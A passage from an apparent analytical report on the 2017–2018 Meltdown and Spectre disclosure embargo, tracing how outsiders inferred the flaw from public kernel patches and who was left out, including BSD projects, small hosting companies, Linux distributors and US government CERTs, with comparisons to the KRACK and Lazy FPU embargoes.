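| End of October | An Intel engineer posts KAISER patches | Intel wants kernels hidden from programs, despite the cost | Corbet |
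| November | Windows test versions start to do the same | The problem is not in Linux | The Register |
| 17 and 30 November | Large KAISER patches for Arm chips | Intel's chips may not be the only ones | Flashpoint |
| 4 December | A series of 60 patches, with the new name Kernel Page Table Isolation | Senior developers are giving it priority | Gleixner |
| 14 December | Amazon warns cloud customers of reboots on 5 January | Cloud companies have a date to meet | The Verge |
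| 18 December | Linus Torvalds merges the first part | The work cannot wait for the next release | The Verge |
| By 20 December | Torvalds expects the patches to go into old kernels too | Systems already in use are at risk | Corbet |

*Public signs of a hidden flaw, October to December 2017*

Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, adds new features to the kernel during a short merge window. Several weeks of release candidates follow, when he normally accepts only important fixes. He broke with this routine on 18 December, a day after the fourth release candidate of version 4.15, by accepting preparatory patches that reorganised the code. He said they also helped to "fix KASLR leaks", which was the reason already given in public.

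Two days later Corbet, LWN's editor, wrote that developers would ordinarily debate such a deep change for years, and that this one had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". He still described its purpose as protecting KASLR. He expected the main part to wait for the next merge window, about a month away, but on 30 December he reported in *Kernel page-table isolation merged* (Corbet, 2017) that Torvalds had already merged it, several weeks ahead of that schedule.

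Hosting companies were reading the same lists. Marty Puranik, chief executive of one such company, Atlantic.net, recalled that employees had noticed the kernel patches in progress. "That's how we found out about it," he said (Dubois, 2018, *Anatomy of a Security Flaw Announcement*).

Up to this point, outsiders could tell that the big companies were worried about a hardware problem involving kernel memory, but not what the problem was.

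### Two words from AMD

The new code treated every x86 processor, a family made by both Intel and AMD, as unsafe. A comment in it read "Assume for now that ALL x86 CPUs are insecure". Unless this changed, the patch would slow AMD's chips to protect them from a flaw they did not have.

Tom Lendacky of AMD sent the change to the public list late on 26 December. It replaced two lines of code so that the kernel would mark a processor as insecure only if AMD had not made it. Lendacky wrote that AMD's design does not let a program with low privileges make memory references, "including speculative references", to more privileged data when those references would cause an error.

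Readers could tell where to look from the phrase "speculative references". KAISER officially addressed leaks based on how long a processor takes to refuse a read, but Lendacky's sentence was about what a processor does before it refuses. AMD's chips did not need the patch because they never made the speculative references he described, so Intel's presumably did. Anyone who then searched for published work on speculative reads of kernel memory could find Fogh's July post, which described most of the attack.

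Chris Williams, then US bureau chief of The Register, told The Verge that the email "was the trigger". He said nobody had mentioned speculative references in public until then.

Lendacky had a fair commercial reason for asking for the exemption, and kernel developers expect people to explain their changes. He could probably have written only that AMD had tested its chips and found them unaffected. That would also have been a clue, but a much weaker one, because it would have suggested a difference between Intel and AMD chips without identifying it. The patch record shows that his change reached the kernel's development tree on the afternoon of 3 January, Central European time, about seven hours before the flaws became public. By then, his explanation had been on the public mailing list for a week.

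### The guesses of New Year's week

On 1 January, a software developer who blogged as "python sweetness" spent a few hours collecting publicly available information for *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), which many people shared. The developer called it mostly guesswork, but much of the reasoning was good.

The author argued that weaknesses in address randomisation alone could not explain the panic, because researchers publish a new way round it about every six months. Somebody had removed comments from the code, and the main documentation file was missing. The kernel applied the fix at start-up only if it detected an affected processor, using the same mechanism as for a famous hardware bug in Intel's Pentium chips, so the flaw was probably in the hardware. Employees of Intel, Amazon and Google were copied into the emails. Since Amazon and Google ran large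 clouds, the author suspected that the flaw broke the separation between cloud customers.

All of this was right or nearly right. The author then wrongly guessed that the mechanism was a new form of Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The guess was reasonable, because the Graz group had announced a new Rowhammer variant on 4 December. The post does not mention Lendacky's email, so comparing it with the next day's article gives a fair idea of what the email added.

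John Leyden and Chris Williams published that article in The Register at 19:29 on 2 January. They combined the blog post's evidence with Lendacky's sentence and Fogh's experiment. They suggested that Intel's chips finish executing an instruction that reads kernel memory before they check whether the program has the right to do so. At best this would help attackers get round KASLR, and at worst it would let them read passwords and keys from the kernel. The reporters thought the worse case more likely because Linux and Windows developers were both making large changes quickly, but they labelled their explanation as speculation.

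They had described Meltdown correctly without anyone confirming it, but they had not found Spectre. The article presents a single flaw in Intel's chips and describes the Arm patches as protection for KASLR. Puranik's staff also expected one bug, and Flashpoint wrote that on 2 January it had not known there was more than one vulnerability. Page table isolation blocks only Meltdown, so people who worked backwards from it could find only Meltdown. Google had kept Retpoline, its defence against Spectre, out of public view.

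### 3 January

The next morning a researcher known on Twitter as brainsmoke posted a screenshot with the message "Bingo! #kpti #intelbug". A copy of the tweet on AskWoody (2018), a site that covers Windows updates, shows his account name as Erik Bosman. He was a PhD student in the security group of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, and his program read kernel memory from an ordinary user's account, according to an update to The Register's article. The Register had also seen another program that could leak a tiny amount of kernel memory.

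According to The Verge, Bosman was one of the few kernel researchers not under the embargo, and he used the rumours to work out where to look. He had spoken on related work at a hacker congress in Leipzig six days earlier. In a second tweet he added that the attack needed no page faults, the errors that a forbidden read normally causes, and that the key was getting the right things into and out of the cache.

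The programmer Pavel Machek also sketched an attack, which he sent to the Bugtraq security mailing list at 22:31 Central European time, 29 minutes before the official announcement. His message, *Intel CPU bug forcing page table switch during syscalls?* (Machek, 2018), linked to Bosman's screenshot and described the attack in a few lines of code. The program would read a kernel address, then touch one of two places in memory depending on what it had read. A second part would check which of the two was in the cache. This is a simplified form of Meltdown.

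The decision to publish had been made several hours earlier. Reporters had been writing to people who might know about the flaws. The Graz team had decided to say nothing before Google or Intel did, but once the proof of concept was circulating, Google sent word that the embargo would end that day at 2 p.m. Pacific time. Google said publicly that the embargo ended early because existing reports and growing speculation in the press and among researchers raised the risk of exploitation.

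That reasoning holds for Meltdown. An attacker who followed Twitter on 3 January knew which chips to attack, had two nearly complete descriptions of the method and could see that it worked. Most potential victims knew only of a rumour. Six more days of official silence would have kept the explanation from them while giving attackers time.

The case for early publication is weaker for Spectre, which nobody outside the embargo had described. In principle, Google could have published Meltdown alone and held back the two Spectre variants until 9 January. But the companies had prepared joint announcements, the two flaws shared much of their explanation, and a public account of how speculative reads leave traces in the cache would have prompted processor researchers to look for more flaws. Even so, Spectre might have stayed secret for the remaining six days. Because it was published early, some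 defences were not quite ready. The code for Retpoline, which Google had meant to release together with the flaw, came out a day later, partly because of the disorderly end of the embargo, according to The Verge.

### Whether The Register should have published

Williams defended the article by arguing that the secret was already out and that people needed to know how important it was to install the coming patches. He told The Verge that an attacker skilled enough to use the flaw would probably have found it without the article.

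The critics mainly objected that spreading the news left companies less time to finish their patches, when everyone in the industry assumed that the embargo existed to give them that time. Puranik said that many people were still testing because they believed they had until 9 January. Microsoft released its whole monthly update six days early, with the Windows fix and 33 others in it, by Flashpoint's count. Intel said in its statement of 3 January that the companies had planned to wait a week because more software and firmware updates would then be available.

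Williams's argument about clever attackers is correct but incomplete. Every piece of the article was public, and Bosman, Machek and the Graz group show how quickly a specialist could put the pieces together. But many more people can follow a good summary than would have read through kernel mailing lists over Christmas. The article saved attackers some work by explaining how Lendacky's email and Fogh's experiment fitted together, and it led many more people to look. Bosman succeeded the morning after it appeared, though with his background he could have worked it out from the email alone.

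The case for warning users was weaker on 2 January than it would have been a week later, because most Windows users could not install a fix yet and few people run a Linux kernel straight from Torvalds. A warning still had some value, since administrators could set aside time and watch for updates.

Even without the article, it seems unlikely that the secret would have survived until 9 January. The python sweetness post was already spreading on 1 January, database users were sharing alarming benchmarks, and anyone could study the complete fix in the Linux source code. The secret might well have lasted two or three more days, though, which would have been of some value to companies in the last stage of testing.

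### Leak or inference

An embargoed secret can be published before the agreed date because someone inside the embargo leaks it or because outsiders infer it from information they are allowed to see. A smaller group and stricter agreements make leaks less likely, but they don't stop people from reading a public patch.

In its letter of 31 January to the House committee, Intel wrote that detailed information about the flaws "was leaked to the public" before the scheduled date, and it divided its account into what it did before and after "the leak". It did not name a leaker or describe a leak. Puranik also said that the news "got leaked early", so Intel may have been using the word loosely.

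The record does not support the claim that the details leaked. The detailed information came from Project Zero's technical report, which Google published deliberately, and Intel calls this Google's "public release" in the same letter. The Register's account was neither detailed nor confirmed. On the day of Google's release, Intel complained of "inaccurate media reports", which is hard to reconcile with a leak of the real details. The steps that led to the reporters' conclusion are all dated and publicly archived, as are the wrong turns. People who had been told the secret would have been unlikely to guess Rowhammer or miss Spectre.

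Some of the evidence does suggest that insiders talked. In mid-November LWN mentioned rumours of further, undisclosed ways to get information out of processors. The Register reported rumours from the end of the year about a severe bug in the software that runs virtual machines, and its reporters knew that an embargo was due to lift early in January. They may have worked out the date from Microsoft's calendar or been told it. If insiders did talk, they seem to have revealed only that a secret existed and roughly when it would become public.

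Lendacky's email falls between the two categories. He worked for a company inside the embargo and posted an accurate, revealing detail to a public mailing list, but he did not describe the flaw, and there is no sign that he meant to give anything away. His slip let others infer the flaw, which might otherwise have taken them days or weeks longer.

The embargo ended mainly because outsiders worked out the secret from public clues, including an important slip by AMD. In its letter, Intel justified telling few companies, and telling them late, by citing the risk of premature disclosure. But none of the known clues came from a computer maker or any other company that Intel brought in at the end of November. Kernel developers, including Intel's own, wrote the patches, and AMD was one of the three companies that had known since 1 June.

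## Operating system projects and hosting companies that were left out

Many operating system projects and hosting companies learned of Meltdown and Spectre on 3 January 2018, at the same time as the public. They then had to rush to fix flaws that Microsoft and some Linux developers had been working on for months.

### The BSDs and illumos

The BSDs are free operating systems descended from a version of Unix written at the University of California, Berkeley. The four main ones are FreeBSD, OpenBSD, NetBSD and DragonFly BSD. Each has its own kernel, so its developers could not use the Linux patch and had to write their own page table isolation.

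Only FreeBSD got a warning. The project's security officer, Tetlow (2018), wrote in *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* that its security team heard in late December and was briefed under a nondisclosure agreement, with publication planned for 9 January. Benno Rice, a member of FreeBSD's core team, said on a conference panel in Sydney that the notice came about eleven days before the embargo broke, which means around Christmas (Edge, 2018, *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*). Shawn Webb, co-founder of the FreeBSD offshoot HardenedBSD, wrote that Intel told FreeBSD only after researchers who knew the secret had pushed hard for it (Webb, 2018, *Embargo/Foundation questions, Intel CPU/speculation bugs*). He didn't name the researchers, and he called his text a rough draft.

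Even if the embargo had lasted as long as planned, FreeBSD would have had about 17 days over the holidays to make a change that Linux developers had spent two months on. Tetlow wrote on 8 January that the late notice had delayed the fixes. He hoped to finish writing the Meltdown patch for 64-bit PCs and servers that week, test it into the following week and then move on to older releases, but he gave no release date. For variant 2 of Spectre he planned to use Retpoline, a defence that the compiler adds when it builds a program. FreeBSD's supported releases used old versions of their compiler, and he did not know whether the compiler's developers would patch those versions. Earlier notice might not have solved this, since FreeBSD could hardly have asked those developers for patches without telling them why.

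Levy (2018), whose questions Webb was answering, wrote in June that any agreement with Intel did not seem to have helped FreeBSD release protections, even several weeks after the flaws became public.

FreeBSD developer Losh (2018) writes in *Spectre & Meltdown* that the other BSDs and OpenSolaris found out when the flaws were published. By then OpenSolaris continued as illumos, which the cloud company Joyent used to run its customers' machines.

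DragonFly BSD had fixes within about 48 hours of the disclosure (Sherrill, 2018). If it had joined the embargo, it would have released its fix on 3 January with the others, so its users lost about two days. Sherrill's *Intel vulnerability discussion* concludes that without the embargo the project could have fixed the flaw "5 months and 29 days sooner", but a public fix in the summer of 2017 would have exposed the flaw while nobody else had a defence. Sherrill argues more convincingly that even if the BSDs have 1 per cent of the market, the flaw affects almost all of their users, and telling the projects would have taken very little work.

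Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, was angrier. He said only "Tier-1" companies had received advance information, and called this "selective disclosure" rather than responsible disclosure. Slashdot's *OpenBSD's De Raadt Pans 'Incredibly Bad' Disclsoure of Intel CPU Bug* quotes these remarks from the news site iTWire.

### The smaller hosting companies

Small hosting companies were as exposed as Amazon or Google, but they were left out of the embargo. On 3 January the American host DigitalOcean told customers that Intel's "strict embargo" had significantly limited its ability to understand the potential impact. Tung reported in *Meltdown-Spectre* that the House committee quoted this complaint in its letter to the companies.

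Edouard Bonlieu of the French hosting company Scaleway contacted two competitors, Packet and OVH, and they set up a Slack channel to share what they knew, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. DigitalOcean, Linode and Vultr joined at the start. Within about a week, Amazon's cloud division and core members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu teams had joined too, so some insiders were now helping companies that the embargo had left out. Digital Journal, citing Ars Technica, counted more than 25 of these second-tier providers. Nathan Goulding of Packet said the channel had replaced "a painfully slow game of telephone".

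Linode (2018) kept a dated public log, which shows how long the work took. On 4 January it blamed "incomplete information provided by hardware manufacturers" and stopped all unrelated maintenance. On 8 January it was still waiting for microcode. It began rebooting its machines for Meltdown around 10 January, with the last reboots due on 18 January. On 8 February it confirmed that all machines running its main virtualisation system were protected against Meltdown, but it had no schedule yet for Spectre fixes.

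Linode's customers received about 24 hours' warning of each reboot. One customer with nine servers there complained that a single reboot took down three of them, including one that handled its domain names, with too little notice to switch to a backup. Its site was down for less than 15 minutes. The customer pointed out that Linode would have liked advance notice too.

Katie McLaughlin of the web host Divio said on the Sydney panel that her team had switched off many functions so that sites stayed up but nobody could change them. Three weeks later the platform was still not fully back to normal. The Swiss host cloudscale.ch (2018) installed a kernel with Retpoline on 26 February, 54 days after publication. The embargo did not cause all of this delay, since the hosts also depended on unfinished microcode and kernel updates.

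| Party | Learned of the flaws | State of the fix | Stated cost or complaint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Late December, under a nondisclosure agreement | Unfinished on 8 January, no release date | Late notice delayed the fixes | Tetlow |
| DragonFly BSD | On publication | Meltdown fix within about 48 hours | The embargo "hurt the fix process" | Sherrill |
| OpenBSD, NetBSD, illumos | On publication | Nothing ready on 3 January | OpenBSD: those below Tier-1 "just gotten screwed" | Losh, Slashdot |
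| DigitalOcean | On publication | Still assessing the impact on 3 January | The embargo limited its understanding | Tung, DatacenterDynamics |
| Linode | On publication | Meltdown reboots from about 10 January | Incomplete information from hardware makers | Linode |
| Divio | On publication | Not fully back to normal after three weeks | Sites went read-only | Edge |

*Late and excluded parties, January 2018*

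Corbet, who chaired the panel, worried that telling only the largest clouds early gives them a competitive advantage. Webb similarly asked why a customer who cares about security would choose a small host if Amazon hears about flaws first. Leaving small hosts out of an embargo in order to protect their customers may therefore push those customers towards the companies that helped to run it.

### The Linux distributors

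Most people get Linux from a distributor, which is a company or project that combines Torvalds's kernel with other software and supplies the updates. Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical (which makes Ubuntu) are companies, and Debian is a volunteer project.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, accused Intel in August 2018 of having "siloed" Red Hat, SUSE and Canonical. He said Intel briefed each company separately and wouldn't let them talk to one another, so each developed a different fix (eWeek, 2018). By his account, Intel never told Oracle, which also sells Linux, and did not allow Debian into the embargo. He said kernel developers "yelled" and pleaded until Intel let them talk to one another in the last week of December 2017.

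Other developers support the main charge. Gleixner (2019) wrote in his slides, *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, that Intel had a separate team for each distributor and that the distributors could not talk to each other. Lutomirski (2018), another kernel developer, wrote in *Handling of embargoed security issues* that very few developers of the main kernel outside Intel heard in good time, and that they had no way to reach the people working for the distributors. Christopher Robinson recalled having to argue for including other commercial Linux companies, which also fits, because Red Hat might not have known whom Intel had already briefed.

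The dates are less certain. Gleixner said that Intel told Red Hat and SUSE in September, but Robinson said that Red Hat officially heard at the end of November. Robinson worked in product security, so some of Red Hat's engineers may have known earlier. The kernel developers' dates are also inexact. Kroah-Hartman puts Horn's discovery in July, although Horn had reported it by 1 June, and Gleixner wrote in his slides that the embargo ended five days early instead of six.

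The accounts agree more closely about October. Kroah-Hartman heard rumours on 25 October, after another large operating system vendor had pressed Intel to tell the kernel developers. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security at Google, said on the Sydney panel that he had tried around then to have the maintainers of the code for Intel-type chips informed, and that Google employees needed approval to tell a colleague. Gleixner dates a partial disclosure of Meltdown to the same month. Intel did not tell those maintainers about Spectre until 21 December, 13 days before publication.

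Spectre gave companies more reason for secrecy than Meltdown because, as Cook pointed out, its fixes could not be passed off as KASLR work, and the words "speculative execution" would have given the flaw away. That explains why the work had to happen in private, but not why distributors who already knew could not compare notes, which would not have increased the number of companies holding the secret. Separate briefings can still limit what one careless person reveals, if each company knows only a part. Keeping the distributors apart led to three competing sets of Spectre patches, all of them broken, according to Gleixner.

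The kernel community also lacked a way to join an embargo like this one. Its security team normally keeps a software flaw secret for seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Company lawyers wanted nondisclosure agreements, but the community is not a formal body and could not sign one. The community later adopted a formal procedure for hardware flaws. Jiri Kosina, another kernel developer, wrote on the Ksummit-discuss mailing list that the episode had done lasting personal and business damage to almost everyone who had to take part.

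### The reply to de Raadt

On the panel that SearchSecurity reported, Doerr gave the insiders' general answer, that each additional person makes a leak more likely.

This argument is a good reason not to tell every hosting company in the world, but a weak reason not to tell a few operating system projects. In the earlier toy calculation, which gave each organisation a 0.5 per cent monthly chance of leaking, adding five more projects for the last five or six weeks lowers the chance of keeping the secret from 53 to 52 per cent. If each of the five were ten times as likely to leak as the others, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. The case for leaving them out therefore depends on whether they were unusually bad at keeping secrets.

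Several Slashdot readers argued that OpenBSD no longer received notice because it had published fixes early in the past. They had no evidence that this was Intel's reason, and the theory does not explain why NetBSD, DragonFly and Debian heard nothing.

OpenBSD's record on embargoes is mixed. In May 2014 de Raadt declined to join a mailing list that gives advance notice of flaws, writing that OpenBSD's volunteers had no time for it and that their process was "simply commit & publish". A month later he complained that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had warned other systems about a set of flaws but not OpenBSD. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Embargoes handling* collects these remarks and concludes that OpenBSD has a "bad habit" of cooperating poorly with embargoes but has never technically broken one.

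Qualys (2017), a security company, describes what looks like a clear breach of an embargo by OpenBSD. Qualys had found Stack Clash, a flaw in which a program's stack grows until it runs into another region of memory. On 12 May 2017 it asked OpenBSD to accept an embargo until 30 May, and OpenBSD agreed before seeing the draft. On 18 and 19 May, other vendors noticed that OpenBSD had publicly patched the code. Qualys asked why and received a reply but no explanation. Less than two weeks later, Horn wrote to the chip makers.

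### KRACK

KRACK, short for Key Reinstallation Attacks, is a flaw in WPA2, the encryption that nearly all Wi-Fi networks used in 2017. Mathy Vanhoef discovered it and described it in a paper with Frank Piessens.

When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The device installs the key when the third message arrives. If the access point gets no answer, it resends the third message, because radio messages often go missing. An attacker can block the answer to force a resend, and a vulnerable device then installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. WPA2 combines the key with that counter to produce the stream of bits that scrambles each packet. After the reset, the device uses the same stream for different packets, so an attacker who can guess the contents of one can work out the other.

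Vanhoef told OpenBSD about the KRACK flaw on 15 July 2017 and suggested a patch, with publication tentatively set for the end of August. De Raadt objected that it is "very discouraging" for an open-source developer to write a patch and then hold it back for a month. As a compromise, Vanhoef allowed OpenBSD to patch silently. Vanhoef gave this account on the flaw's website, which Cuza (2017) quoted on a BSD mailing list in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*.

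Vanhoef then realised that the flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard itself and brought in CERT/CC, which notified vendors widely on 28 August. Publication moved to 16 October, but OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August, 47 days earlier. Fichtner (2017), replying to Cuza, noted that the release date matched the original deadline and questioned whether Vanhoef had made a concession. OpenBSD developer Stefan Sperling said that the project had stuck to its original agreement and that Vanhoef had given "an agreeing nod".

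OpenBSD had permission to release its KRACK patch early, so it did not break the embargo. But the episode helps explain why insiders were wary of OpenBSD. For 47 days anyone could study the patch while most other systems had no fix, and Vanhoef decided to notify OpenBSD later in future embargoes.

Sperling defended the choice on behalf of his users, arguing that a long embargo exposes them to any insider who might misuse the flaw and that OpenBSD did not know who the other insiders were. Embargoes do carry this risk, but users of every other system faced it too, and OpenBSD's patch put them at slightly greater risk.

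### Lazy FPU

In June 2018 Intel was keeping another flaw under embargo, and this time OpenBSD's developers worked it out from outside.

A processor's floating-point unit (FPU) has its own registers, which hold the numbers it is working on. These registers often hold encryption keys too, because Intel's instructions for the AES cipher use them. When an operating system switches from one program to another, it has to save the old program's registers and load the new one's. Some systems did this lazily to save time, leaving the old values in place, setting a control bit that disabled the FPU, and swapping the values only if the new program tried to use it.

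Cyberus Technology's *Intel LazyFP vulnerability* describes the attack, in which a program reads the disabled registers and the processor speculatively carries out the next instructions with the previous program's values before it handles the error. Those instructions leave a trace in the cache, as in Meltdown. The fastest version read about 3.3 megabytes a second. The defence is to swap the registers at every switch between programs, which slows modern processors very little. Linux had done this by default on all modern processors since version 4.6. Thomas Prescher of Cyberus, who had helped find Meltdown, discovered the flaw with Julian Stecklina of Amazon.

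Intel declined to work with OpenBSD and DragonFly BSD under the embargo, according to The Register's *Intel chip flaw* (2018). Both projects then published fixes. OpenBSD's commit message gave three reasons for the change. Two concerned speed and power use, and the third was that "post-Spectre rumors" suggested the control bit might not block speculation and could expose AES keys. The message was accurate and specific, like Lendacky's email about AMD's chips.

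De Raadt also discussed the problem at the BSDCan conference. Colin Percival, a former FreeBSD security officer, wrote a working exploit within a couple of hours of the talk, according to isopenbsdsecu.re. On 13 June Velvindron (2018), in *Intel FP security issue*, noted on a public security list that the fixes were visible and asked whether there was any reason to continue the embargo. Intel published that day, two weeks before the planned date of 27 June. Cyberus recalls that the original date was in August, so Intel may already have moved it once.

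The projects still needed time to get the fix to users. NetBSD added its code the next day but did not yet switch it on automatically (maxv 2018, *CVS commit*). FreeBSD patched its 11.1 release on 21 June (FreeBSD 2018, *Lazy FPU State Restore Information Disclosure*). OpenBSD (2018) dated the patch for its older 6.2 release 24 June, so some of its users waited longer than FreeBSD's. The damage was probably small, because modern Linux and Windows were already safe and The Register had heard of no exploits in circulation.

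People disagree about how OpenBSD knew. Bryan Cantrill, then Joyent's chief technology officer, said it had received a leak, and Percival also believed somebody had told de Raadt. De Raadt denied this in a message quoted in Firmware Security's *On Intel not talking to OpenBSD about recent FPU vuln*. He wrote that Intel had not answered OpenBSD's requests to be included, and that OpenBSD had then guessed Intel had made a mistake. Since the project's own message mentions rumours, a pure guess seems unlikely. Somebody may well have told OpenBSD, but the project had not agreed to keep the information secret.

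Percival's main complaint applies either way. He thought de Raadt should have contacted other vendors when he heard of something serious, instead of publishing at the first opportunity.

### What exclusion does to a secret

Leaving out the BSDs in 2017 did not expose the secret, because their developers did not know there was anything to find. The clues that ended that embargo came from insiders' patches and emails. By June 2018 kernel developers were looking for flaws related to Spectre, and a rumour was enough for OpenBSD's developers to identify the right control bit. Leaving developers out helps protect a secret while they have no reason to look for it, but once they start looking, they are free to publish what they find.

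OpenBSD did something similar a week later, on 19 June, when it switched off hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core. Its developers strongly suspected that this sharing would make several Spectre-like flaws exploitable (*OpenBSD disables Intel's hyperthreading due to security concern*, 2018). Eight weeks later Intel announced L1 Terminal Fault, which exposes data to other virtual machines on the same core. Intel had not told OpenBSD about that flaw either.

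A promise from OpenBSD would not have guaranteed silence, as Stack Clash shows. With KRACK, though, it kept to the date it had first accepted and rejected only the extension. Inviting OpenBSD in with a short, fixed deadline would probably have kept the secret better than not contacting it at all, and for Lazy FPU a week's notice would have been plenty. Vanhoef's remedy of telling OpenBSD late works for a small fix like the one for Lazy FPU, but it works badly for something like page table isolation, for which FreeBSD's eleven days were far too few.

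Webb wanted to abandon selective notice and publish everything at once, so that all vendors could start at the same time and work together. For Meltdown that would have meant publishing in the summer of 2017, and Cook noted that systems would then have gone months without any fix. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the same panel, answered this kind of argument by saying that state attackers had probably learned of the flaws from the insiders' communications anyway. He offered no evidence, and even if he was right, publication would have revealed the flaws to every other attacker.

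The hosting companies are an easier case than OpenBSD, because they buy Intel's products and can sign agreements. Intel told them more the next time. DigitalOcean's *A message about L1TF* credits Intel with sharing information about L1 Terminal Fault sooner. The earlier notice let the company start its defences on 13 August 2018, the day before publication, and it finished the first phase on or shortly before 17 September.

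## CERTs and governments that were not told

The companies also kept the secret from the public bodies that warn others about computer flaws. In the United States these were US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team and part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and CERT/CC, which works closely with it. Intel told the House committee that both learned of Meltdown and Spectre from the publication of 3 January 2018. According to SecurityWeek, none of the seven companies the committee questioned had told either of them earlier.

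### Who in government knew

US-CERT said in its alert of 4 January that it had learned of the flaws the day before. According to The Verge, Will Dormann, an analyst at CERT/CC, likewise said that his team found out when the researchers' websites about the flaws went live. Intel discussed the flaws with US-CERT on 3 and 5 January.

In February 2018 the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) asked 12 organisations in writing whether they had told any American or foreign agency about the flaws before publication, and what had come of it. At a hearing on 11 July the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk (2018).

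The same article reports that Arm's witness, Joyce Kim, said Arm had also notified the government before publication. But in her written testimony, Kim said that Arm did not communicate with the US government before the first variants became public. Arm did warn the government about the fourth variant, which became public in May 2018, and brought its chief architect from Cambridge to brief DHS. The reporter probably confused the two occasions, so Thune's statement stands.

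IBM's warning is hard to trace. *Tech vulnerability disclosure process is flawed, lawmakers warn* (Lynch, 2018) reports on a joint letter of 17 July in which Thune and Greg Walden, who chaired the House committee, wrote that one company had informed "CERT" about a month before disclosure. That company was presumably IBM, and the date would be early December 2017. But CERT/CC told the Senate that nobody had involved it before publication, and US-CERT says it learned of the flaws on 3 January. Lynch may have mixed up the organisations, since he places CERT in Massachusetts, while CERT/CC is at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. IBM may have told another office, or its message may have reached someone who did not pass it on.

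The National Security Agency (NSA) was suspected of having already known about the flaws, because it sometimes keeps flaws secret to use them for espionage. A committee of government agencies decides whether to disclose such flaws. According to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018), Rob Joyce, the White House cyber coordinator, said on Twitter that the NSA had neither known about nor exploited Meltdown and Spectre, and that his answer had "no lawyerly caveats". Joyce had run the agency's hacking division until 2017 and was well placed to know, but outsiders can't check his denial.

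There is less evidence about other countries. Intel told the House committee that it had planned to brief "governments" before 9 January and did so promptly after the early publication, but it named only the American one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published guidance by 4 January, since the American alert links to it. The centre may have had advance notice, but an agency can write basic advice about installing updates in a day. It is unclear from Intel's letter when German or Japanese agencies learned of the flaws. CERT/CC sometimes shares early reports with partner centres in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands to reach more vendors, but in 2017 it had no report of these flaws to share.

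### The advice to replace the processor

Within about a day of Google's announcement, CERT/CC published a note on the flaws that proposed replacing the processor as the solution. On 4 January, Hanyecz (2018), in *Security Kernel-memory-leaking Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign*, quoted this advice on a mailing list of African network operators and asked whether everyone was "frantically ripping CPUs out of servers/routers".

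The advice to replace processors was well reasoned, because the flaws are in the hardware. Art Manion of CERT/CC repeated in July that fixing most of them would require newly designed processors. But nobody could act on the advice. VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018) pointed out that there may have been no unaffected processor to buy. The note also made software updates seem second best, although they were the only protection most people could get.

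CERT/CC withdrew the advice a day later and told people to apply updates instead. Intel spokeswoman Agnes Kwan told VentureBeat about the change, saying that CERT/CC had corrected "some inaccuracies" and that Intel was working with the centre to replace a reference to "some application updates". CERT/CC said its understanding was developing quickly as it talked to vendors and ran its own tests.

Intel had a strong financial interest in the change, since a DHS-sponsored centre had just told the public to replace Intel's products. But there is little sign that Intel dictated the text. The correction was right, and the current version of the note, CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), still says that some application updates help, the phrase Intel wanted removed. The note now calls replacing processors in existing systems impractical and advises buyers of new ones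 to consider how much the patches slow each kind of chip.

The Verge plausibly linked the bad advice to the embargo. A day or two of notice would probably have prevented the mistake, because any engineer in the group could have explained what people were able to buy. CERT/CC also had to do a lot of ordinary coordination after the disclosure. The note's entries for Dell and three of the four main BSD projects date from 8 January, and it still lists the computer makers Acer, HP and Toshiba as "unknown", even after its last revision in 2022.

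### The Chinese customers

On 28 January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some Chinese companies before it told the American government. The companies included the computer maker Lenovo and Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs*. Senator Thune later said his committee had confirmed that the telecoms company Huawei also knew about the flaws before they were made public, CyberScoop reported in *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

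The Journal did not say when Intel told Lenovo. It was most likely in the confidential memo of 29 November to computer makers, which would have given Lenovo 35 days' notice. Huawei may have known for much longer. Press reports of the hearing don't identify who told it, but Huawei designs chips based on Arm's technology. Within ten days of Horn's report, Arm told the companies that design their own processors for its architecture. If Huawei was one of them, it knew in June 2017.

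Lenovo said that a nondisclosure agreement protected the information, and Alibaba called the idea that it had shared anything with the Chinese government "speculative and baseless". Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who ran a security firm, thought it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew about the flaws, because the authorities routinely monitor such communications. Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reports that witnesses at the Senate hearing also thought it likely.

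Williams's argument rests on how the Chinese state usually behaves, and it could hold even if neither company broke its word. Nobody has produced evidence that China obtained the details or used them. In its memo, Intel told recipients to encrypt sensitive questions, which would have hindered interception but not an official with access inside the company.

Bill Nelson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Senator Maggie Hassan wanted ways to require the government's equipment suppliers to notify DHS promptly. Thune said that Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary", but that its close ties to the Chinese government raised further questions about supply chains. Intel declined an invitation to testify, so Arm was the only company that did.

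Lenovo sells computers worldwide, and Alibaba's cloud customers share machines as Amazon's do. Not telling the two companies would have left their users unprotected, including Lenovo's many American ones. Manion told the senators that it is very hard to avoid notifying people outside the United States, and that a coordinator cannot control their relations with their own governments.

The senators had a better case when they complained that Intel had not told the US government. Intel could have told both US-CERT and Lenovo. Once it had accepted the risk that the Chinese government would find out, keeping the flaws secret from US officials did little to hide them from states that could exploit them. It mainly prevented those officials from preparing for an attack that a foreign government might already have been able to carry out.

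### Intel's reasons

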